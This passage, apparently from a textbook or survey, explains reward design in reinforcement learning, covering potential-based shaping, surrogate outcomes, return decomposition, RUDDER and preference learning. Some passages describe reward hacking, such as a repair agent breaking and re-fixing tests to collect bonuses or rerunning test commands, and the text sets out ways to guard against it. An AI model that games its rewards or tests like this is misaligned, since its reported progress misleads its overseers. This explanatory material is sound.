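Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For several standard algorithms, a learner that receives potential-based bonuses makes exactly the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ as its estimate of the action values. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate, and the learner has to correct any errors in it. Suppose a wall separates a robot from a goal 2 meters away, and to get around it the robot must first move 5 meters in the opposite direction. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the robot loses 5 points before it gains any. It would regain them later, but a robot that mostly repeats the actions that have earned reward so far may stay at the wall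 for a long time.

The best potential would be the value function of the best policy. The expected reward for each action, bonus included, would then be

E[r + γV(s′)] − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is the action's advantage. The agent could choose perfectly by looking one step ahead. But a designer who could write that function down would already have solved the task. This is the temporal-difference formula for δ with a hand-written forecast in place of the critic, so the designer is supplying the very thing the agent was supposed to learn.

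Potential-based bonuses also have no effect when a language model is trained with GRPO on total rewards. They add the same constant to every attempt, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Crediting each step only with the rewards that come after it doesn't help when all four attempts fail. The bonuses from a step onward total −Φ(s), which acts as a baseline. This can reduce the variance, but when every outcome is 0, the update is still zero on average. *SpeechGym*'s bonuses produced a signal from failures because they don't cancel. Learning from failures in this way requires the designer to prefer some failures to others, and that preference is an addition to the goal.

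Potentials are most useful to learners with a critic, since they supply sensible forecasts before the critic has learned any. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes using a language model's ratings as the potential. A wrong rating can waste training time, but it can't change which policy is best. Two earlier systems, Eureka and Text2Reward, lack this guarantee because they have a language model write the reward code itself. For the potentials to cancel exactly, the designer should rate each situation once and use the same number when the agent enters and leaves it.

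### A procedure for adding bonuses

1. Write down the final goal as a score for whole trajectories before thinking about bonuses. For a software-repair agent, the score might be 1 if the hidden tests pass and the agent has deleted nothing it should have kept, and 0 otherwise.

2. Express progress as a potential. If ten tests fail at the start, Φ could be 0.05 times the number of them that now pass, and 0 once the task ends. Going from two passing tests to six earns 0.2. Breaking two of them again costs 0.1, and repairing them earns 0.1 back. With a plain bonus for every repaired test, the agent could break and repair the same test all day.

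3. Keep the outcome in the reward throughout. If the training method needs bonuses that don't cancel, make them small and phase them out. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2.5 rewarded it for running helper agents in parallel and for getting them to finish, and reduced both rewards to zero during training. The outcome then has to correct any bad habits the bonuses left behind, which it can do only for habits that affect the score.

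4. Score some awkward trajectories by hand before training: a loop, a long failure that collects every bonus, and a short success that collects none. If the failure beats the success, the bonus needs to change. Published rewards often have faults of this general kind. Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to reward functions from earlier research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

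5. Log the outcome and the bonuses separately, and measure the outcome on tasks outside the training set. With a potential, the discounted bonuses should total −Φ(s₁) in every attempt, so any other total means there is a bug in the code. With other bonuses, the sign to look for is the one in Verma's run, a rising total and a falling outcome.

Penalties can block an exploit that someone has already thought of. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for repeated attempts at a fix could rerun the same test command. It therefore subtracts a point for steps that match known patterns of this kind and never adds one, so the agent can't earn points from the check. An agent can still avoid these penalties by doing very little, which is another reason to keep the outcome in the reward.

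Designers can also measure good habits without rewarding them. Yi and Song trained a controller that decides when a language model should search, check or revise its work. They proved that a bonus for checking can make unnecessary checks the best policy. They therefore rewarded only the quality of the final result and used their measures of checking and revising for analysis. On 20 held-out customer-service tasks, the average quality score rose by 18.2 percentage points.

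## Choosing a substitute when the outcome arrives too late

Designers can't use an outcome in the reward if it arrives long after training has to finish. A job-training program may aim to raise employment over the next decade, and a podcast recommendation may be good only if the listener still enjoys the show two months later. If each update had to wait 60 days for that result, 200 updates in a row would take almost 33 years.

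The usual solution is to train on a surrogate, an earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome. Medical researchers have long used surrogates, such as tumor size in place of survival, and much of the theory comes from clinical trials, where researchers call the action being tested a treatment. For a learning system, the treatment can be a single action or a switch to a new policy.

### Prentice's condition

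Many researchers accepted a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked for more: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The main requirement is that, for someone who knows the surrogate, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome:

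P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S),

where T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. In practice, this means that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and that no hidden factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome.

Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding this is. If a diagnosis of advanced cancer is the surrogate for death from breast cancer, the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease. It must also be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with the diagnosis have the same risk. Broadening the definition makes this second requirement harder to meet.

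A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs, which work through a different mechanism. A learning system keeps changing its policy, so a surrogate that was valid at the start of training may not be valid at the end.

### The surrogate index

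A single early measurement rarely captures every route from treatment to outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several, using two datasets. The first covers past cases and includes their early results S, their background X and their late outcome Y. The second comes from a new experiment and includes the treatment, S and X, but not yet Y. The past cases give the surrogate index,

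μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average late outcome for people with early results s and background x. If the experiment assigned the treatment at random, the estimated effect on Y is

E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | untreated].

Suppose a school system wants to know how smaller classes affect graduation. In past data, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point scored in mathematics and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise the scores by 4 and 2 points, the predicted gain in graduation is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 percentage points.

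The index does the same job as the critic in temporal-difference learning, since it forecasts the final result from an intermediate situation. It relies on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: treated and untreated people are comparable once the analysis adjusts for background. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: Prentice's condition holds among people with the same background.
- Comparability: the same early results and background predict the same late outcome in both datasets, and the past data include every combination that occurs in the experiment.

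These two datasets alone can't show whether the assumptions hold, so Athey and colleagues tried the method on an old experiment with known long-term results. In the late 1980s, a job-training program in Riverside, California, randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to take part and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late outcomes and fitted the index to 13,725 people in three other places, using early employment, earnings and welfare receipt.

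| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index's estimate for all nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true figure, while the average effect so far was almost twice the true figure. The program's effect faded over time, and the index could account for this because it used past data on how early employment related to employment over nine years. For earnings, the six-quarter index predicted a gain of $239 per quarter, and the true gain was $249.

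The full data also let Athey and colleagues test the assumptions. With six quarters of early results, they found no clear sign that the treatment had any further effect on employment, as surrogacy requires. But comparability failed, because the later employment rate in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with the same early results and background. A gap that is the same for treated and untreated people cancels when the method subtracts one group from the other, which may be why the estimate was still accurate. The estimate's precision comes largely from the surrogacy assumption, since without it the same data allow any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

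### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose the outcome is

Y = 2S − 3T,

where T is 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else, and the treatment raises S by 1. If nobody in the past data received the treatment, then Y = 2S in every past case, and the correlation between surrogate and outcome is perfect. The surrogate predicts a gain of 2 × 1 = 2. The true effect is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, a loss.

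This is called the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that neither a strong correlation nor proof that the surrogate affects the outcome can rule this out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out: higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the surrogate, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value. The example breaks the last condition because a treated person scores 3 points lower than an untreated person with the same S.

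The prediction is off by the 3 points of harm that bypass the surrogate. If the treatment did only 1 point of direct harm, the true effect would be a gain of 1, and the prediction would at least have the right sign. A designer who expects a gain of 2 can therefore ask whether the treatment could plausibly do more than 2 points of harm by another route.

The paradox can also arise without direct harm. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the risk. One is whether the treatment might do direct harm. Another is whether something else might explain the correlation. For instance, people with more free time may use an app more both this week and next year, so getting them to use it more this week may change nothing next year. The third is whether the treatment moves the surrogate in the same people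 for whom the surrogate matters. Suppose an extra point of S would add 3 to Y in half of all patients, but the treatment leaves their S unchanged. In the other half, it raises S by 1, which lowers Y by 1. On average, the treatment raises S and a higher S improves Y, but the treatment lowers Y by 0.5.

### The arrhythmia trial

Heart-attack survivors who have many extra beats starting in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die of cardiac causes. Drugs that suppress the extra beats therefore looked likely to save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient. They then randomly assigned a drug or a placebo only to patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, about three-quarters of the first 2,309 recruits. Judged by the surrogate, the drugs had therefore already worked for everyone in the comparison.

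After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) taking a placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research. The investigators stopped giving both drugs early. The increase was largest in deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, with 43 among treated patients and 16 in the placebo group. The trial didn't establish why the drugs increased these deaths.

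*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* cites these drugs as a notable case of the paradox. Without a placebo group, doctors might well have blamed the deaths on the patients' heart disease.

### Recommending for the long term

Streaming services and social networks face a less deadly version of the problem. A click arrives within seconds, but a lasting habit takes months to form. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a podcast recommender in use at Spotify. The earlier system picked the show that a user was most likely to try. The new one ranks shows by

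P(the user tries the show) × (1 + expected number of later days with the show).

The second factor covers about 60 days, so a model learns it from users who first tried the show at least that long ago. For example, if a user has a 10% chance of trying show A and would then return on 2 days, A scores 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, counting the first day. If the same user has a 6% chance of trying show B but would return on 9 days, B scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.6. The old system would recommend A, while the new one would recommend B.

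In the first test, each user received one recommendation on the home screen, and Spotify tracked their listening for 60 days. The results cover the 63% of users for whom the competing policies didn't all choose the same show. Fewer of them tried the show that the new system recommended, but they spent 81% more minutes with it on average and listened to it on 32% more days.

The method assumes that people who find a show through a recommendation are as likely to stick with it as people who find it by searching. The model's predictions matched the test results almost perfectly, which supports this assumption. In a second test, the new system ranked a whole row of shows for nine weeks, and total podcast listening in week eight rose by 1.7%. This matters more than the 81% because it shows that the extra listening didn't merely replace time with other podcasts. Listening time is still only a proxy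 for satisfaction.

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Wang, Ryzner and colleagues screened about 1,000 candidate signals at Pinterest to see which predicted that rarely active users would become regular ones. Saving posts and exploring related ones in depth were associated with a higher chance of regular use, even after the researchers adjusted for how much content each user had seen. Clicks and light browsing across many topics seemed promising before that adjustment but were associated with a lower chance after it. Rewarding recommendations that led to deeper sessions increased the number of weekly users by about 0.1%.

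They also penalized recommendations that users opened and closed within a second. Overall results improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less likely to return, so a surrogate can work on average while harming a minority of users. The researchers cut the limit to half a second for less active users, and a month-long test showed positive trends for both groups.

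In this literature, "long-term" sometimes refers to a short period. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports gains in "long-term retention" on a short-video platform from a seven-day test.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where the consensus among 26 experts was that early results usually point in the right direction for ordinary product changes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 experiments at Netflix and found that an index based on 14 days of data led to the same conclusion as 63 days of measurement about 95% of the time. But the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the longer measurement showed to be worth launching.

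Sigerson and colleagues also describe exceptions, many involving content quality. When Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

### Why optimizing a surrogate can break it

A surrogate that gets the direction of the outcome right for 95% of ordinary changes can still fail when a system searches for whatever raises the surrogate most. Suppose 95 of 100 possible changes raise both the surrogate and the outcome by 1, and the other five raise the surrogate by 3 but lower the outcome by 1. An optimizer will choose one of those five because they raise the surrogate most, and the outcome will fall.

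The correlation between a substitute and the outcome in past data depends on how people behaved under the old policy. Athey and colleagues use ad clicks as an example. If past ads were informative, people clicked because they were interested in the product, and interested people also bought it. People click on clickbait ads without being interested in the product, so clicks no longer predict purchases. Adding time spent on the website to the index helps, but an optimizer can then search for ads that increase both clicks and time spent without leading to any purchases.

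A participant in the workshop gave a similar example. In past experiments, changes that brought more users back after 7 days might also have brought more back after 60. A team could then raise the 7-day figure by sending a notification every seven days, without giving users a better reason to stay. This is reward hacking, and it stays hidden until the 60-day figure arrives.

### Checks to make

The most important check is to follow some cases until the real outcome arrives, keeping a random group on the old policy and comparing its outcomes with those under the new one. In the paradox example, suppose outcomes vary between people with a standard deviation of 10. With 400 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7, which is small enough to tell a loss of 1 from the predicted gain of 2. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate index requires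 at least some long experiments. They also warn that companies tend to stop obviously bad changes early, which leaves little evidence about how well surrogates predict harm.

Designers should also refit the index after each policy change, which again requires a group on the old policy. If everyone in the example receives the treatment, the new data follow Y = 2S − 3. The fitted slope is still 2, so raising S looks just as beneficial as before, and the 3-point loss could be due to anything that changed at the same time. Only untreated cases from the same period can link the loss to the treatment. Each refit must also wait for the outcome, so a 60-day outcome allows about six policy changes a year.

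Until the outcomes arrive, designers should limit how far the policy's actions and early results can depart from those in the past data. The comparability assumption already requires past data on the early results that the new policy produces. That isn't enough by itself, because a new treatment can produce a previously observed value of S in a way that the past data don't include.

A cap on each update, such as PPO's, doesn't provide this protection, since many small updates can add up to a large change. The designer has to measure how far the new policy is from the one that produced the data. A simpler safeguard is to use the new policy for only a random 5% of cases. If the outcome is survival and one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's, even the worst possible policy can then raise the overall death rate by at most 5 percentage points.

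## Fitting step rewards to scores and comparisons of whole trajectories

A surrogate is needed when the outcome arrives too late to train on. In many tasks the outcome arrives in time, but as one score for the whole trajectory. Asking the judge to score every step too is a lot of work and can distort the answers. Efroni and colleagues give the example of people testing an interface, who may give it a lower rating because having to rate every screen makes them impatient.

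Return decomposition avoids asking. A program searches for step rewards that add up to the scores of finished trajectories, and the agent then trains on those step rewards. The standard tool is again least squares, which minimizes the average of

[R(τ) − (r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H))]²

over the scored trajectories, where r̂ stands for the fitted step rewards.

### Solving for the step rewards

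In the additive three-stage job, suppose the judge has scored four trajectories: A, A, A got 2, B, A, A got 5, A, B, A got 3 and B, B, B got 4. The unknowns are a constant c, which is the score for choosing A throughout, and the amounts w₁, w₂ and w₃ that B adds at each stage. The four scores give four equations:

- c = 2
- c + w₁ = 5
- c + w₂ = 3
- c + w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 4

The solution is c = 2, w₁ = +3, w₂ = +1 and w₃ = −2, which matches the judge's formula. No trajectory changed stage three alone, but the last equation still gives its effect because the other equations determine every other unknown in it.

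With as many unknowns as scores, the fit cannot average out the judge's errors. If the judge had given B, B, B a 5, w₃ would come out as −1. Scoring all eight trajectories reduces the effect of such errors. Each w is then the average score of the four trajectories with B at that stage minus the average of the four with A, so the same error would shift it by only 0.25.

More scores don't help if two choices always go together. Suppose the agent always makes the same choice at stages one and two, so that the data contain only A, A, A (2), B, B, A (6), A, A, B (0) and B, B, B (4). These scores show that w₃ = −2 and that w₁ + w₂ = 4, but +3 and +1 fit them no better than +10 and −6. Efroni and colleagues get a unique answer by adding a small penalty on the size of the rewards. If each row of a matrix D lists how often one trajectory visited each pair of situation and action, and y lists the scores,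 their estimate is

r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹Dᵀy,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. With a very small λ, this splits the 4 points evenly, so B seems to be worth 2 at each of the first two stages. If B at stage two costs the agent 1.5 points of effort, the agent will pay 1.5 for something worth 1. A single score for B, A, A would settle the matter, since it is 5 only if w₁ is 3.

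### Giving every step the whole score

*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, by Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, uses an even simpler method that solves no equations. It rewards an action in a given situation with the average score of all past trajectories in which that action was taken in that situation. The paper describes this as uniform credit assignment, because every step of a trajectory gets the same credit for its score. The scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't change how the options rank.

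The averages are accurate when choices at different stages are unrelated, but can mislead when the choices are related. The table shows B's lead over A in the additive job, before rescaling.

| Stage | True lead | Averages over all eight trajectories | Averages over the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| Two | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Three | −2 | −2 | +0.67 |

B at stage three looks like the better choice in the last column because the only one of the four trajectories that includes it also had B at stage one, which earned most of that trajectory's points. Least squares on the same four scores gives −2 for B at stage three.

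Gangwani and colleagues recompute the averages as the agent gathers experience, which can correct such errors. If the agent next tries B, B, A and scores 6, the lead at stage three falls to 0. If it then tries B, A, B and scores 3, the lead becomes −0.5. In one demonstration, an agent had 150 steps to cross a 50-by-50 grid and was scored only on how far from the goal it finished. After 15,000 attempts, the estimated rewards were sensible along the diagonal from start to goal but still inaccurate in the far corners, where the agent had no need to go.

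### Fitting a random sample of steps

Least squares is expensive when trajectories are long, because the program must evaluate every step to learn from one score. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, draw K steps at random from a trajectory of H steps, add up their predicted rewards, multiply by H/K, and fit the result to the score. The estimate is right on average, but the random draw adds a second term to the quantity being minimized:

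H² × (variance of the step rewards within the trajectory) × (H − K) / (K × (H − 1)).

If K = H, the extra term disappears and the method is ordinary least squares. If K = 1, each step alone predicts the whole score, and the solution is Gangwani and colleagues' average divided by H. Values of K in between mix the two.

The extra term favors smooth rewards. Suppose a trajectory of 1,000 steps scores 10 because of one decisive step. With K = 64, the penalty is about 1,460 if that step gets all 10 points and zero if every step gets 0.01. This bias helps if the agent earns its score gradually, as a running robot does, and hurts if a single step decides the result.

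Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to move for up to 1,000 steps and received only a final score. The method generally learned faster than uniform credit and ended with better policies. In most of the tasks it also beat a version without the smoothing term, probably because there are far fewer scores than steps, so many different step rewards fit the scores about equally well. But the final score in these tests was the sum of the simulator's own step rewards, so the results give little evidence of how well the method works for goals that aren't additive.

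### What a sum does to an all-success goal

In the all-success version of the job, only B, B, B scores 1. Fitting a sum of step rewards to all eight trajectories gives a constant of −0.25 and makes B worth 0.25 at every stage. The fitted total for B, B, B is then 0.5, half its real score, and the total for two Bs and an A is 0.25, though its real score is 0. If the fit had no constant and gave A no reward, B would be worth 0.125 at every stage.

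Now suppose picking B at stage three carries a penalty of 0.3 for time or effort. An agent that has already picked B twice skips the last stage, because the fitted reward for B is only 0.25. Finishing would have earned 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and skipping earns nothing. The agent wastes its work on the first two stages even though it is maximizing the fitted rewards correctly.

Scoring more coin-flip trajectories won't help, because 0.25 is already the best fit. If the data came from a more competent agent that picked B nine times in ten at each stage, the fitted reward would be 0.81, and an agent trained on it would finish the job. But the trained agent would also give up 0.3 to pick B at stage three after failing at stage one, when it can no longer gain anything. A sum of step rewards can't make the last step worth 1 after earlier successes and 0 after a failure unless the situation records whether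 anything has failed.

Scoring longer pieces doesn't remove the problem either. In *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) cut each trajectory in two at a random point and train a network so that its scores for the two pieces add up to the trajectory's real score. They note that a piece's score needn't be a sum of step rewards, which makes the method more flexible within each piece. But the network scores the second piece without seeing the first, so swapping endings between two trajectories would leave their combined predicted score unchanged, while in the all-success job the swap can change the real total.

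### Rewarding changes in the forecast

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains an LSTM, a neural network that reads a trajectory step by step and carries information forward, to forecast the final score at every step. The reward for a step is the change in the forecast from the previous step.

The table shows the result for the all-success job if the forecasts are perfect and the agent makes each choice by coin flip. The forecast before the first choice is 0.125.

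| Choices | Starting forecast | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, B, B | 0.125 | +0.125 | +0.25 | +0.5 | 1 |
| B, B, A | 0.125 | +0.125 | +0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B, A, B | 0.125 | +0.125 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, B | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two Bs, picking B instead of A at stage three now adds a full point, so the agent picks B despite the 0.3 penalty for effort. After a failure, B adds nothing, so the agent picks A.

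Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain the benefit with a watch repairer deciding whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The repairer knows the sale price but not the costs of repair and delivery, and delivery comes later. If the repairer adds the expected delivery cost to the repair cost, the decision depends only on an average of immediate results. Perfect forecasts likewise let the agent judge each action by its immediate reward, because the rewards still to come after any step then average zero. After B at stage one, for example, the next reward is equally likely to be +0.25 or −0.25.

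The totals in the table match the real scores. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two reward schemes return-equivalent if every policy has the same expected return under both, so the same policies are best. To keep this property when the forecasts are wrong, RUDDER adds a correction at the end equal to the real score minus the rewards already given. The cancellation resembles that of potential-based bonuses, but here the program learns the forecasts from finished trajectories. Return equivalence guarantees that the best policies stay the same, but it doesn't guarantee faster learning. Giving the whole score at the last step is also return-equivalent, and that is the problem RUDDER was designed to solve.

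These rewards also go out of date as the agent improves, so the network has to keep learning. For an agent that picks B nine times in ten, the starting forecast is 0.729, so the reward for picking A at stage one is −0.729 instead of −0.125.

### When the last situation explains everything

A predictor can forecast a trajectory's score well and still credit the wrong step. Suppose a soccer program sees the scoreboard at every moment. The predictor can read the result of a finished match from the scoreboard in the last frame and ignore the shots that led to the goals, so the last step gets the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem, because later situations explain away the actions that caused the result.

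To address this, they show the network how each situation differs from the previous one. The input then shows a change in the score only when someone scores, so the network must store each goal when it happens. For video games, they subtract each frame from the next but also supply the current frame, so some of the problem may remain.

Forecasting errors can also create false credit. If an error raises the forecast from 0.50 to 0.55, the agent receives a reward of 0.05 for whatever it was doing. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that an LSTM is less prone to this than a network without memory, because its consecutive forecasts use mostly the same stored information and so share most of their errors. They still list false rewards among the method's limitations, along with difficulty on very long sequences.

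### How well RUDDER works

Arjona-Medina and colleagues built three artificial tasks to expose the weaknesses of older methods. In the first, an agent can walk to a bomb and try to defuse it. The attempt succeeds half the time, and success earns 1,000 points at the end. Each step toward the bomb brings a small immediate penalty, and each step away brings a small immediate reward. In the second, the first choice affects the final score, but a long series of random events adds noise to it. In the third, the right first two moves lose 50 points immediately and earn 150 at the end, 18 steps later, while any other opening earns 50 immediately.

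RUDDER needed significantly fewer attempts than every alternative to reach 90% of the best possible return. Its advantage grew with the delay, and in some comparisons the growth appeared exponential. In the third task, the alternatives included several forms of potential-based shaping.

The results on 52 Atari games were much less dramatic. Compared with PPO alone, PPO with RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and slower on 20, and finished with higher scores on 29 and lower scores on 23. A fair coin would produce a split at least as favorable as 29 to 23 about a quarter of the time. The gains were considerable on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards, including *Bowling*, where RUDDER rewarded the actions that steered the ball toward the pins. This pattern makes sense because most Atari games award points soon after the action that earned them, so RUDDER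 is worth the extra network only when delayed rewards are the problem.

Later tests have been less favorable to RUDDER. In Ren and colleagues' robot tasks, fitting step rewards using random samples of steps generally did better. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of predicting a distant score and partly to RUDDER's need for fresh data from the current policy.

In *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, Selvakumar (2026) tested RUDDER on a watch-repair task in which one decision at the start determines a result 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, RUDDER took 3,327 attempts on average to learn the task, with a range of 1,603 to 10,936. Selvakumar's own method averaged 1,532. It counts how often each part of the situation changes after each action, uses a statistical test to find the parts that the action controls, and gives credit only to decisions that affect those parts. It identified the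 right parts in all 20 runs, but the task had only a handful of parts, all visible. Counting changes this way isn't practical for camera images or text.

### Using what a language model already knows

None of these methods uses prior knowledge of the task, so they need many scores to learn connections that a person would guess immediately. Recent work gets some of that knowledge from a language model.

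In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a short program that turns each step into a few meaningful measurements, such as a walking robot's speed and energy use. Least squares then estimates how much each measurement contributes to the trajectory's score. Because there are fewer unknowns, the same number of scores gives better estimates, and on some tasks the agents outperformed those trained on the simulator's true step rewards. The system checks that the program runs, but a program that runs can still omit something important. If it doesn't measure damage to the floor, for example, the fitted rewards can't penalize the robot for that damage, however much data is used.

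*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) uses a language model instead of fitting step rewards. The model reads the finished trajectory and cites the earlier events that best explain the outcome, with a weight for each. If it gives one event a weight of 0.6 and another 0.2, they receive 75% and 25% of the reward. The method can repeat this for each cited event, passing the reward further back while keeping the total the same.

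They tested the method on Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials to make better tools, and moved all the rewards for tools to the end of the game. Ordinary PPO did little better than random play. With games of up to 150 steps, the new method did about as well as Qu and colleagues', and with up to 1,000 steps it earned about twice as much reward. The language model's training probably covered a good deal about how such games work, so the advantage may be smaller in an environment it didn't cover.

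Keeping the total reward the same is less of a safeguard here than it is for RUDDER. Suppose a language model explains every success in the all-success job by citing only the B at stage one, which then gets the full point. Every trajectory still has the right total, but many algorithms, including the usual form of PPO, credit an action only with rewards that come after it. No reward follows the actions at stages two and three, so the agent has no reason to prefer B there. RUDDER avoids this problem because its reward for a step depends only on what has happened so far, whereas an explanation depends on how the trajectory ended.

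*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies RUDDER's idea to models that reason in text before they answer, using the model being trained as its own forecaster. It splits the reasoning into segments and, after each one, measures the probabilities the model assigns to the known correct answer and a reference solution. A segment that raises these probabilities gets more credit. The alternative, finishing the reasoning many times from each point and counting the successes, took 100 GPU-hours for 30 questions.

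| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four of the five tests after the same number of updates. Its biggest lead amounts to fewer than two questions on a 30-question AIME. RREDCoT used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, and GRPO might have done as well with the same amount.

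The method can penalize good reasoning that differs from the reference solution. If a geometry problem has both an algebraic and a visual solution, and the reference is algebraic, a sound first step toward the visual one may make the reference less probable. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the credit could be nonsensical in such cases, but expect such cases to be rare in the mathematics problems used for training.

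### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each one. A program can learn step rewards from such comparisons by choosing the rewards that make the judges' choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. With γ = 1 in that model, the log-odds that a judge prefers the first attempt equal its total reward minus the second's.

In the additive job, A, B, A scores 1 point more than A, A, A, so the model predicts that judges will prefer it 73% of the time. Conversely, a 73% preference implies a difference of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1 point, and a 95% preference for B, A, A over A, A, A implies a difference of about 3 points. With enough comparisons, we can therefore recover +3, +1 and −2, but not the constant of 2, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

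This works only because judges sometimes err, since perfectly consistent choices don't show how much better one attempt is than another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. An agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. But judges who never err prefer the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their choices don't show whether the agent should gamble.

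The missing constant can also make an agent learn the wrong behavior. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons of short segments of behavior, as did much later work. If segments have the same length, adding a point to every step's reward doesn't change either one's chance of being preferred. Suppose an agent should lose 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Rewards of +1 per step fit the comparisons equally well, but an agent trained on them will avoid the goal for as long as it can. Knox and colleagues found that this ruined learning in their experiments unless they corrected for it. Many researchers avoid the problem by making every attempt the same length, so an agent can't gain by stalling.

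### Judging the decision instead of the result

Researchers usually apply the Bradley-Terry model to behavior by assuming that people compare sums of rewards. Knox and colleagues question this assumption with two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds toward the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car swerves to avoid an imminent crash and scrapes the wall. Only the second clip shows damage, so a sum of rewards favors the first, although most people would presumably prefer the second.

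Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the actions fell short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)),

where V* is the value of a situation if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 5. The first car starts in safety, earns 0 and ends in a situation worth −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second starts in a situation worth −5, since a scrape is the best it can hope for. It loses 5 and ends in safety, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The regret model predicts a strong preference for the second clip.

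The sum of rewards also reflects luck. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the sum favors buying the ticket. The full regret model scores the ticket by its average result, so it counts the purchase as a mistake.

Knox and colleagues tested whether regret or summed reward better predicts people's preferences by asking online workers to compare segments from a simple delivery game. Regret predicted their choices better, and agents trained on rewards fitted with the regret model behaved more in line with the game's real goal. The regret model assumes that judges can recognize a good decision. That was reasonable for a small grid with a visible destination, but it is less so for a chess position or a long piece of code.

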